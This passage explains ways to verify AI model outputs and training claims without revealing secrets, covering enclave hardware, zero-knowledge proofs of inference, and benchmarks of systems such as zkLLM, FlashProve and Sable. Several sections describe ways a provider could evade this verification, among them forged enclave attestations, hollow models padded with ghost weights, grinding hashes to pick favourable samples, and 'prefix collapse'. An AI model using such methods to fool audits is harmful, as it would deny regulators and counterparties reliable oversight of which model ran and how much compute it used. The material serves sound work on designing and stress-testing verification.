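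If the host is a rival state, the exclusion removes most of the protection. C's intelligence service could open the case in its own laboratory, work on it for as long as it liked, and easily afford a $1,000 device. A should assume that C would get any weights A sent to an enclave in C's hands. The risk is smaller if B hosts A's model, but A would still be relying on B's restraint.

C wants integrity, meaning evidence that A's declared model produced the bomber count, but A owns the machine. If A extracted the attestation key from one of its Intel servers, it could sign a report stating that the declared model had produced any number A chose. An enclave report from A's machine is therefore weak evidence for C unless C can make sure that nobody has tampered with the machine.

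### Guards, seals and better chips

The most direct remedy is to keep attackers away from the memory slots. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that confidential computing needs enclosures that prevent physical attacks, or at least detect and record them. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering through changes in the hardware's physical properties. According to the workshop summary, layers of defenses may not stop a state outright, but they should make covert attacks more expensive.

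Detecting tampering helps C more than it helps A or B. If C finds a broken seal, it can reject every count the machine has produced since the last inspection, but by the time B finds one, its photographs may already have leaked. To keep data secret, the enclosure has to erase the keys as soon as anyone opens it, as the hardware modules that banks use for signing keys often do. That is harder for a server that needs constant cooling and occasional repairs. A tamper-evidence standard proposed for treaties also relies on inspection.

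Replacing the memory encryption would address the cause, but it requires new processors. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for them as unrealistic as of 2026, and notes that Intel discontinued the stronger PC version partly because of its performance. Chuang and colleagues call for research into encryption that works with a terabyte of memory without losing the old guarantees.

### Proving where the machine is

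A machine in a guarded building is much safer than the same machine in C's laboratory, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. The Ritual engineer could run Google's published start-up firmware on a suitable Intel machine at home and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data center.

*TEE Anchor* proposes that the organization running the machines sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. A's key server would check the usual report, then confirm the identifier matches a certificate from an organization A trusts. The extra check added about five milliseconds in tests. Intel now ships a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. AMD can issue special attestation keys that identify cloud companies, but apparently can't do this for other organizations. A group called Proof of Cloud instead sends people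 to confirm which provider controls a machine. This is slow, but it doesn't require trusting the provider's own claim.

A and B need only one machine, so they could record the identifiers themselves instead of using a certificate system. Either way, the method stops an outsider from substituting another machine but doesn't protect against the organization that runs the approved one. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to that organization's machines. The method suits A and B if they both trust whoever runs the building, but it is of little use to C if A runs it.

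Open hardware could reduce the need to trust Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, but it wouldn't stop an interposer unless it also had stronger memory encryption or tamper resistance. It's also a long way off. The Ritual engineer describes a four-year program just to build a chip that signs with a physically unclonable function, and says a complete open enclave still needs a feasibility study.

### AI on both sides of the software problem

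AI has made software flaws much easier to find. The AViD workshop summary quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model had "found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system. A confidential virtual machine contains an operating system, so an attacker with such a model has a lot of code to search for flaws. A and B can run the same kind of search before they approve a program, but they have to fix every important flaw they find, while the attacker may need only one that they missed.

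*Formal verification* could help defenders. It means writing a mathematical proof, which a computer checks, that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. Testing can only try some of the inputs. Experts have usually needed a long time to write such proofs, but AI could reduce the effort.

Each proof covers a particular property, not the software's security as a whole. A proof that the loader and aircraft counter never misuse memory, whatever input they receive, would remove a common way of breaking into an enclave. A and B would also want a separate proof that the program never sends the photograph anywhere except to the model. The operating system and the GPU's drivers are much larger than the aircraft counter, so leaving out unnecessary parts would still help.

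Adam Chlipala of MIT argued at the workshop that cheaper verification could also help eliminate hardware flaws. That would help prevent mistakes like the one behind Mior. But a proof about software normally assumes that memory returns the last value the program wrote, and DDRop makes that assumption false.

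## How can a proof show that a hidden model gave an answer?

C can't rely on an enclave report from A's own machine, but a zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on the machine. A can compute the count on any computer, and C can check the proof on its own computer.

### What A proves

When they made their agreement, A gave C a commitment c, computed from the weights w and a random number s. Now A publishes an answer y to a query x. A is the prover, C is the verifier, and the proof supports one claim:

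A knows w and s such that c = Commit(w, s) and y = f(w, x)

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the verifier knows the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) but not its weights. They stress that the proof shows that the answer came from the committed weights, not that it meets any outside standard. C therefore learns nothing about how well the model counts bombers.

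The word "knows" is essential because many different files share each hash, although nobody can find two of them. Weights that match c and give whatever count A wants probably exist, so a proof that they merely exist would be worthless. Thaler (2023) makes the same point about passwords in the textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. Someone logging in must show that they know a password matching the stored hash, not just that one exists.

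For a language model, the claim also has to cover the rule for choosing each token and the rule for when to stop. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a recent proof system, includes both. Without a stopping rule, the beginning of a valid answer would also count as valid, so a company could cut its answers short.

C's case needs a different change, because x is A's own satellite photograph, which A also wants to hide. A could commit to the photograph as well and keep it secret. C would then know that the declared model gave this count for the committed image, but not whether the image was genuine.

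### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system of this type needs three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and A follows the rules, C accepts the proof.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, C rejects the proof, except with a tiny probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** C learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.

Cryptographers define the third property precisely using a *simulator*, a program that produces a fake record of the exchange between A and C without having the weights. If C can't tell the fake from a real record, C can't have learned anything about the weights from the real one. This doesn't contradict soundness, because the simulator is allowed to choose C's random questions in advance, while A is not.

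Strictly speaking, the systems described here are *arguments*, not proofs. Thaler explains that convincing arguments for false claims can exist, but that finding one takes an enormous amount of computing power.

### Turning the network into equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI models usually run on floating-point numbers. The computer rounds these after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. Rounded to three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Solberg notes that the order can change with the number of requests a GPU handles at once, and that one changed token changes every token after it.

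The developer therefore converts the model to whole numbers first. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) writes each real number as a whole number times a scale. With a scale of 0.01, 0.37 becomes 37 and 0.52 becomes 52. Their product, 1,924, stands for 0.1924, so the program divides by 100 and rounds to get 19, which stands for 0.19. The proof covers the whole-number model, whose answers can differ from the original's.

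The equations use a *finite field*, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. After each addition or multiplication, the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. If p is 101, then 60 + 60 = 19. Fields are useful because two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so checking them at a random point will almost certainly show that they differ.

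The remainders also create a danger. If p were 101, A could claim that 60 and 60 add up to 19, and the equation would hold. Solberg's system uses p = 2,130,706,433, which makes the arithmetic fast, but every sum then needs a proven limit. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 529 million, which is safe, but a few times as many products could exceed p. Older systems use 77-digit primes, far larger than any value in the model.

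A field has no natural notion of rounding. Qu and colleagues' solution is for the prover to supply the rounded result and prove that it is right, which takes much less work than proving each step of a division. To show that 1,924 / 100 rounds to 19, A proves that

100 × (2 × 19 − 1) ≤ 2 × 1,924 < 100 × (2 × 19 + 1)

or 3,700 ≤ 3,848 < 3,900. Square roots work the same way, with squares in the inequality.

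### Checking a matrix product

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A layer multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Suppose A claims that L × M = N, where

L = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

M = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

N = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

C could multiply L by M itself, but there is a faster check, known as Freivalds' algorithm. C picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and calculates both sides of L(Mr) = Nr:

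- Mr = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), so L(Mr) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
- Nr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

If A had changed the last entry of N from 50 to 51, Nr would end in 145 instead of 143, and C would reject the claim.

The check avoids multiplying one matrix by another. For matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, the width of one model that Solberg tested, it takes 79 million multiplications, compared with about 134 billion to compute the full product by the ordinary method.

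If an entry of N is wrong, the false product can pass only if the errors in that entry's row cancel out when multiplied by r. Once C has picked the other entries of r, only one value of the entry that multiplies the wrong one makes them cancel. If C picks that value at random from a field of size p, a false product passes with a probability of at most 1/p.

C must keep r secret until A has fixed N. If A knew that r would be (1, 2), it could replace the last row of N with (45, 49) and still pass the check, because 45 + 98 is also 143.

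### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' check still requires C to have all three matrices, including the weights. The sum-check protocol reduces a claim about whole matrices to a claim about one number from each.

It starts by extending each matrix to a formula that also has values between and beyond its entries. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. For N, the formula is

N(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v) · 19 + (1 − u)v · 22 + u(1 − v) · 43 + uv · 50

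When u and v are 0 or 1, this gives the original entries. But C can also ask for N(2, 3), which is 38 − 66 − 172 + 300 = 100. With the same kind of formula for L and M, the rule for multiplying matrices becomes

N(2, 3) = L(2, 0) · M(0, 3) + L(2, 1) · M(1, 3) = 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100

The protocol then runs as follows:

1. C picks the point (2, 3) at random, and A claims that N(2, 3) = 100.
2. A sends the polynomial g(k) = L(2, k) · M(k, 3), which works out to 2k² + 18k + 40.
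3. C checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. C picks another random value, k = 4, and calculates g(4) = 144.
5. A claims that L(2, 4) = 9 and M(4, 3) = 16. C checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

Suppose A had put 51 in the last entry of N. Then N(2, 3) would be 106, and A would have to send a different polynomial in step 2 to pass the check on the sum in step 3. Two different quadratics agree at at most two points, so the false one would almost certainly give the wrong value at C's random k. A would then have to lie about L or M as well.

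For larger matrices, A and C repeat steps 2 to 4 once for each binary digit of the column number. A matrix with 5,120 columns, padded with zeros to 8,192, needs 13 rounds. A sends three numbers per round, or 39 in all, while each matrix has 26 million entries.

### From the answer back to the query

At the end of the sum-check, C still needs to know that L(2, 4) is 9 and M(4, 3) is 16.

M contains weights, which A committed to in advance. C could check an ordinary hash only by seeing the whole file, so A needs a *polynomial commitment*, which lets A prove the value of the formula at a single point without revealing the entries. A must either use this kind of commitment from the day of the agreement or prove later that it matches the hash C already has.

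L contains the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs. The claim that L(2, 4) = 9 is therefore a claim about the previous layer, and A and C can run another sum-check to test it. They work backwards through the model until they reach x. If C has x, it can calculate the last value itself. This layer-by-layer method is called GKR, after its inventors' initials.

### Lookup tables for the other steps

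Between the matrix products, a model applies functions that are hard to express as additions and multiplications. One is *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. It replaces each score z with e^z and divides each result by their total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%.

For such functions, A and C agree on a table that lists every allowed input with its output. A then proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table, without revealing the pairs. To check the input and output together, C picks a random number α, and A combines each pair into the single number input + α · output.

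Suppose A's secret values are 2, 3 and 2, and the table contains 1, 2, 3 and 4. A counts how often it used each entry, giving 0, 2, 1 and 0, and proves that

1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3) + 1/(X + 2) = 2/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3)

The left side has a term for each secret value, and the right side has a term for each table entry that A used. If A had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(X + 5), which no set of counts could match. C picks a random X, and A uses sum-check to prove that the two sides are equal at that X. The same method proves the inequalities for rounding, with a table of allowed differences.

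Solberg points out that the check can fail in small fields. If A used the forbidden 5 exactly p times, the terms would add up to p/(X + 5), which is zero in the field, so the check would miss the cheating. Running a 32-billion-weight model on 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups, far more than Solberg's p, so the system splits them into batches of at most about a billion.

### Removing the conversation

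So far, C has had to answer each of A's messages with a random number. The *Fiat–Shamir* method lets A create the whole proof alone. Wherever C would pick a number, A hashes everything it has sent up to that point and uses the result instead. A can't choose its polynomial to suit the number, because changing the polynomial changes the hash.

But A can keep changing a detail and hashing again until it gets a convenient number. In the 13-round example, a false claim would have a chance of passing of up to 26/p, or one in 80 million for Solberg's p. An intelligence agency could easily make that many attempts. Solberg therefore draws the random numbers from an extended field with about 2¹²⁴ elements and calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the whole proof. After 2⁶⁰ attempts, a cheat's chance of success would still be at most about one in nine trillion. This assumes the hash function behaves like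 a truly random one.

The result is a single file that C can check years later or show to other countries. Some rival methods can't produce such a file. Qu and colleagues report that systems based on a technique called VOLE need the prover and verifier to exchange gigabytes of data, while a zkGPT proof is 101 kilobytes.

### Keeping the weights hidden

The sum-check example isn't zero-knowledge. When A revealed that M(4, 3) = 16, it gave C an equation for the four weights:

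6 · M₀₀ − 9 · M₀₁ − 8 · M₁₀ + 12 · M₁₁ = 16

Four such equations, from four different random points, would usually be enough to calculate all the weights. Real systems can have the same problem. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and each one reveals some coded values derived from the weights. A client could recover every weight after about 19,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends the system, as it stands, only for models whose weights are already public.

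The usual remedy is to add a random polynomial as a mask. A commits to the mask first, then runs the sum-check on the real polynomial plus a random multiple of the mask. C can still check the total, but the individual values it sees look random. A also has to keep the final values inside the commitments and prove that they multiply correctly without revealing them. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes the extra work for a zero-knowledge sum-check as negligible.

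A should therefore check that any system it plans to use is zero-knowledge, because a proof can be fast and compact without hiding anything. Even in the zkGPT paper, Qu and colleagues prove completeness and soundness but say only that zero knowledge "can be incorporated" with masking polynomials.

### zkLLM and zkGPT

Many current systems build on the designs of zkLLM and zkGPT. Both use sum-check for the matrix products and lookups for the rest, but they improve different parts.

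Sun and colleagues designed zkLLM for cases where a company wants to show a regulator that an answer came from its secret model. The company commits to the weights once. For each prompt, it computes the answer, then builds the proof by working backward from the output to the input. The regulator checks the proof against the prompt, the answer and the commitment.

Their main contribution concerns *attention*, the part of a language model that decides how much each token should draw on the others. Attention uses softmax, and a table listing every possible row of scores would be impossibly large. zkLLM handles it in five steps:

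1. The company proves the matrix product that gives the scores.
2. It subtracts a number from all the scores in a row, chosen so that their exponentials add up to 1. The exponentials are then the shares, and no division is necessary.
3. It looks up the exponentials digit by digit. For example, e^(−4.57) is e^(−4) × e^(−0.5) × e^(−0.07), so three tables of ten entries can replace one table of a thousand.
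4. It proves that the shares in each row add up to 1, within a small tolerance for rounding.
5. It proves the matrix product that combines the shares with the other tokens' data.

The company doesn't have to prove how it calculated the number it subtracted in step 2, because the shares wouldn't add up to 1 if that number were wrong by more than the tolerance allows. The drawback is that slightly different numbers can all pass, so the proof doesn't fix the result to the last digit. Solberg's system does fix it exactly, because each step has only one acceptable output.

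zkLLM ran on a GPU and handled models with up to 13 billion weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls it a milestone, because it took the field beyond the much smaller image networks of earlier work.

Qu and colleagues wanted to prove GPT-2, a smaller model, quickly on ordinary processors. Besides having the prover supply the results of divisions and square roots, they made three improvements:

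- **Fewer roundings.** Normalization, which rescales the numbers in a layer, needs a mean, a variance and a square root. Earlier systems rounded after each one, and every rounding needs its own proof. zkGPT combines the formulas and rounds once, which is also at least as accurate. In attention, merging steps removes nearly 30% of the roundings.
- **More parallel work.** The prover commits to all the rounded values at the start, so the checks on different layers don't have to wait for one another. Qu and colleagues call this "circuit squeeze".
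- **Cheaper arithmetic.** The whole-number weights have few possible values, so the prover can calculate their products in advance and look them up. For one GPT-2 matrix, the team estimates that this and related shortcuts make a main step of the proof about ten times faster.

Researchers disagree about how much of a model each system proved. Sun and colleagues describe zkLLM as covering the entire inference process. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) say that zkLLM covered only particular components, such as softmax, and that zkGPT was a partial implementation for a single token. Several of them work for Lagrange Labs, which developed the competing DeepProve system, so they have an interest in the comparison. DeepProve covers every token of an answer and still relies on sum-check and lookups.

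### What the proof leaves exposed

A proof doesn't hide the query from the prover, so B still has to hand over its photograph if A runs the model. *NanoZK* (2026) treats hiding the prompt from a company as a separate problem from proving that the company ran the right model.

A zero-knowledge proof does not stop the answer itself from revealing information about the model or its training data. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) defines zero knowledge for a commercial service relative to what the service already returns, including the answer and the number of tokens used. Membership inference, extraction and distillation therefore work as before.

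A may also want to hide the architecture, since C could learn something about the model's weaknesses from the size and arrangement of its layers. zkLLM assumes that the verifier knows the architecture, but *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that hides it along with the weights. The method represents the network as a graph of matrix operations, then hides the graph's shape by using a second proof to show that the first is valid.

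In Solberg's system, the prover must abandon the proof if a value inside the model grows too large for its allowed range. Song warns that such failures depend on hidden values and can leak information about them over many queries. If A used such a system to give B proofs, B could submit altered photographs and note which ones A failed to give a proof for.

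## What do these proofs cost now, and what do they leave unproved?

Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it, but the amount needed has fallen quickly. In 2024 a system called ZKML, running on a server with 128 virtual processors, took 3,652 seconds to prove a run of a small version of GPT-2, according to Song. In November 2026 Anthropic released a system that proves the output of a model with 400 billion weights at about 110 tokens per second on one GPU.

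### How the cost fell

zkLLM, also from 2024, moved the work to a GPU. On an NVIDIA A100, it took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. A year later, Qu and colleagues proved GPT-2 with zkGPT in 21.8 seconds on ordinary processors. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, infer that the input was only 32 tokens long, which works out to 0.68 seconds per token. They also list DeepProve, which proves whole replies in zero knowledge on ordinary processors, at up to 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 270M, another small model.

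Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while older proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. A proof also has to account for every intermediate result. Solberg counts about 600 billion of these for a 32-billion-weight model reading 16,384 tokens. They don't all fit in memory, so his prover works through the model one layer at a time and recalculates what it can't store.

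Newer systems use numbers of 31 to 64 bits, which a GPU handles much faster, and build their commitments from hashes instead of elliptic curves. Hash-based proofs should also withstand quantum computers, which a cheat could use to forge elliptic-curve proofs. But the newer proofs take up megabytes or hundreds of megabytes, compared with less than 200 kilobytes for a zkLLM proof.

### The position in late 2026

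Three recent systems can prove models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the company's system, FlashProve, as a way for customers to check that a reply came from the model they were promised and not from a cheaper substitute. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token (about 17 billion of 400 billion). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds without a GPU. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. It can hide the weights for only a limited number of batches of proofs, which Solberg gives as 688,127, or 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

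Attestable, a start-up, announced its system on 11 August and reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company calls its benchmarks alpha results and the 16,000-token window a temporary limit. Xia and colleagues take the speed from the company's blog post, so that figure deserves less weight than those that come with published code.

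Solberg's Sable proves whole replies from Qwen2.5-32B and two newer Qwen models. Its code is public, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so it would be unsuitable for A's secret weights.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens in context | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 1 A100 | 2,048 | 2.6 | Under 200 kB | Yes |
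| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | 1 H100 | Up to about 16,000 | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | Yes, according to the company |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 17B of 400B weights per token | 1 H100 | 1,024 | 17 for one request, 111 in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 44 | 135 MiB | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 41 | Up to 477 MiB | No |

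(A MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte.)

Dividing the time per token by the number of weights used makes the progress clearer. Per trillion weights, zkLLM takes about 30 seconds per token, FlashProve (in batches) and Attestable take about 0.6 seconds, and Sable takes 0.7 seconds with 4,096 tokens. Proving has become roughly fifty times faster in two years, partly because of newer GPUs. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for the most powerful models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

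### Why the speeds are hard to compare

Xia and colleagues warn that published performance figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level, number format and input length. Batching increases total speed but makes each customer wait longer. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) cites the project's own guide for a speed of 17.4 tokens per second with one request and a combined 111 with 24 at once. At those speeds, a 1,024-token request takes about 59 seconds alone, while a batch of 24 takes about 221 seconds, nearly four times as long. The evidence of secrecy is also weaker for batches because, according to Song, FlashProve's computer-checked proof of zero knowledge so far covers only single requests.

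The systems also prove different things. FlashProve's rate of 111 tokens per second counts the tokens in the prompt. Solberg reports that each proof by default checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token of a finished reply, but against a looser standard. Sable checks every token it generates.

Proving time per token rises with text length because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384, the same total. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens avoids most of this increase. Xia and colleagues measured proofs of fine-tuning and found that the work of opening the commitments to the fixed weights hardly changed between 64 and 2,048 tokens. If inference behaves the same way, a test on a very short text will overstate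 the proving time per token for longer ones.

The developers also calculate overhead differently. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Song gives a range of 71–93 times and specifies that the comparison is with *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads existing text. Prefill is much faster per token than writing because the model can process all the tokens at once.

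Solberg reports a lower ratio for Sable, 41–50, but his baseline is his own program for running the integer version of the model. Ordinary 8-bit software on the same GPU processed a 4,096-token prompt and produced the first token in 0.46 seconds. Sable's proof for that length took 92.5 seconds, about 200 times as long.

These proofs are practical for a few important answers. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. A model that counts aircraft would probably be much smaller than these language models, and C could wait a day for proof of a single count. B would have more difficulty getting a proof for each of thousands of photographs, because A might need dozens of GPUs generating proofs for every GPU running the model.

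Users also have to trust the code that checks the proofs. The FlashProve team wrote two checkers, a fast one and a slow one that it formally verified, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the verified protocol and the working code match exactly.

### A proof about an integer copy

FlashProve, Sable, zkLLM and zkGPT all prove computations done with an integer version of a model, but most companies serve the floating-point version. FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick picked a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B differed at 13.7% of positions.

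These differences add up over a long reply. If disagreements were independent, Sable's version would match the original for 20 tokens in a row only about 5% of the time. An honest company that served the floating-point model and tried to prove the reply afterwards would often be unable to produce a valid proof, because the integer version would give a different reply.

The obvious solution is to serve the integer version. Solberg wrote a program that does this. It generates text about as fast as ordinary 8-bit software when serving one user, and at 79% of that software's speed when serving 32. The model becomes somewhat less accurate. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises by 8.3%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary 8-bit version. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored 1.3 to 1.7 points below the originals.

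Using more precise numbers would recover some of the lost accuracy. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits instead of 8 in part of the attention calculation would remove 37% of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B, but that proofs would take 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long at 16,384.

The integer copy is a manageable problem for agency A, which can convert its aircraft counter to whole numbers, test that version, commit to it and use it for every count it publishes. C then receives a proof about the model that produced the count. This is harder for a commercial provider, which has to replace heavily optimized software and persuade customers to accept a slightly worse model.

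### Hollow models

Gong and colleagues show that a company can commit to a model that is much smaller than it appears. In their Hollow-LLM attack, the company declares a large architecture, puts a small model inside it, and fills the rest with "ghost weights" that do not affect the answer.

The simplest version uses the way language models are built. Each layer calculates corrections and adds them to its input:

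output = input + corrections

If the last matrices used to calculate a layer's corrections contain only zeros, the corrections are zero and the layer passes its input on unchanged. A company could declare 80 layers, make 60 of them empty this way, and run only the other 20 when a customer sends a query. The answer would be the same as running all 80. Gong and colleagues can also make a model look wider than it is by giving it large matrices in which only a small part carries information.

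The proof is valid because the committed weights, run through the declared architecture, do give this answer. Soundness only rules out proofs of false claims. Someone adding a million numbers who knows that all but ten are zero can get the right total by adding those ten. A proof that the total is right doesn't show how many additions they made.

The attack saves little if the company must prove every answer, because it still has to prove all 80 layers, which costs far more than running them. It becomes profitable when auditors request proofs for only a few answers, an arrangement that Gong and colleagues also consider. The company can then answer most queries at the cost of the small model while charging for the large one.

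A customer can defend against this by judging the model by its performance instead of its declared size. If an outside evaluator tests the model behind a commitment, later proofs show that customers are getting the same model, which may be hollow but passed the test. C is in a similar position, since a small model can count bombers and C only wants to know whether A's declared model produced the count.

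The attack matters more for rules about computing power. According to Razzaq, one of Anthropic's proposed uses is to let regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference, which could help them enforce limits on the pace of AI development. Suppose inspectors used proofs from a declared 400-billion-weight model to estimate how busy A's GPUs were. If the model were hollow, some of those GPUs would be free for other work, including training. Song adds that such a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation but doesn't show which GPU ran it.

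### Proving a random sample

Several groups are trying to check only part of the computation, which could make proofs faster to produce and avoid the integer copy. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), for example, propose a sampling method because full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights.

The difficulty is stopping the prover from choosing convenient samples. Song describes an earlier system, SLP, that took 1,259 seconds to prove 5 of the 163 blocks in Llama 2 70B, three of them chosen at random. A prover who faked half the blocks eligible for random selection would escape all three random checks about one time in eight. If the prover's own hash picked the samples, a dishonest prover could change a detail and try a new selection every 12.5 milliseconds, and would usually succeed within a fraction of a second. SLP therefore needs random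 numbers from an outside source.

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, takes enough samples to make such retries hopeless. Despite its name, it comes from an independent researcher and not from Anthropic. It works roughly as follows:

1. The provider commits to the weights, the number formats, any hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens.
2. The model answers the query in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, while the server records intermediate results.
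3. The provider commits to this record.
4. A hash of the commitment selects blocks of the computation and generated tokens to check. Blocks that take more work are more likely to be selected.
5. For each selected block, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded input and shows that the recorded output is within an allowed rounding error.

Because every check starts from the recorded input, rounding errors don't accumulate from one layer to the next. Song tested the error limits on five models, and the checks didn't wrongly reject any of about 1.85 million blocks.

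The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools. Suppose a cheat affects half of the computation in one pool. Each sample has a 1/2 chance of missing it, so the chance that all of them miss is

(1/2)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰⁵

Song assumes that a determined cheat might make 2⁶⁴ attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is then at most

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

or about one in 2.2 trillion. Giving the same assurance against smaller cheats takes more samples:

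| Share of a pool that the cheat affects | Samples per pool | Total samples | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1× |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95× |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1× |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6× |

A cheating provider can't retry as freely if someone else supplies the random numbers after the provider has committed. Song's version for this case uses 153 samples and leaves a risk of about one in a million that cheating goes undetected.

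### What the samples miss

At the default setting, the guarantee covers only cheats that affect at least half of a pool. Song warns that a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still be accepted. That seems too pessimistic for large cheats if one bad sample is enough to reject a proof. A cheat affecting 49% of a pool would then go undetected across 105 samples with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰². But a cheat affecting 1% would pass on the first attempt about 35% of the time, and a prover that could retry would soon succeed.

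Song designed the system to catch providers who cheat to save money. Such cheating tends to affect most of the computation. For example, sending a query to a smaller model makes nearly every block wrong. The system isn't meant to catch someone who runs the full computation and then changes a few tokens. This makes it a poor choice for C, because A would cheat to publish a different number of bombers, not to save on electricity, and changing "14" to "9" might affect very little of the record.

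Some cheats that save a lot of work can also go undetected. One, which Song calls "prefix collapse", skips the upper layers for the earlier part of a text and records zeros in their place, so that the later calculations look consistent. Song estimates that it could save about 70% of the work of reading a prompt in an 80-layer model, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. With that share wrong, about one attempt in 70 would go undetected. Song considers this cheat exotic and excludes it from the guarantee, and hasn't measured how much it would harm the answers.

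With long texts, a provider can also skip earlier tokens that have very little influence. The effect is as small as ordinary rounding, so the checks can't detect it. In tests on Qwen3-4B with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, skipping these tokens could have saved 34–55% of the computation, or 19–37% if the server recorded an additional value from the attention step.

Sampling also still takes a lot of computation. On a Blackwell workstation GPU, the 153-sample version took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights. In total, proving the reply took about 103 times as long as generating it. The proof was 8 MiB and took 11 seconds to check. Song hasn't yet proved that this version is zero-knowledge. The system has also run on all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, but with only six samples. On a 30-billion-weight model, it has proved only selected calculations, with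 the weights involved made public.

To save computation, Song suggests committing to every reply but proving only about 1% of them, chosen at random. A provider that cheated on a thousand replies would almost certainly have to prove at least one of them. But if A gave a single false bomber count, it would have a 99% chance of never having to prove it, unless C could demand a proof of that count.

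## How can a party check claims about training data that it may not see?

An inference proof shows that an answer was computed with the weights A committed to, but it doesn't show where those weights came from. C may suspect that A trained the aircraft counter on photographs stolen from C. B may want to know whether the training images included enough snow-covered airfields before it relies on the counts. A won't show the images to either party, so it needs another way to support its claims about them.

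| Claim | What can support it | How far researchers have got |
|---|---|---|
| A trained the model on the declared dataset | A proof of training, or training inside an enclave | Proofs of single training steps; enclave training of a model with 124 million weights and fine-tuning of one with 8 billion |
| The dataset includes a given record | A short proof from a tree of hashes | Cheap, once A has committed to the dataset |
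| The dataset excludes a given record | A sorted tree, or a search inside an enclave or a proof | Workable in principle for exact copies; altered copies are harder |
| The dataset has a stated composition | A program that counts records inside an enclave or a proof | Enclave tests on a large collection of books |
| Training used no more than a stated amount of computation | Proofs of sampled steps, plus a record of network traffic | A design with cost estimates |
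| Training was differentially private | A proof, or an enclave that checks the training | Proofs for very simple models; enclave checks for language models |
| The model reaches a stated score on a secret test | An enclave that holds both the model and the test | A commercial Google model |

### Committing to the records

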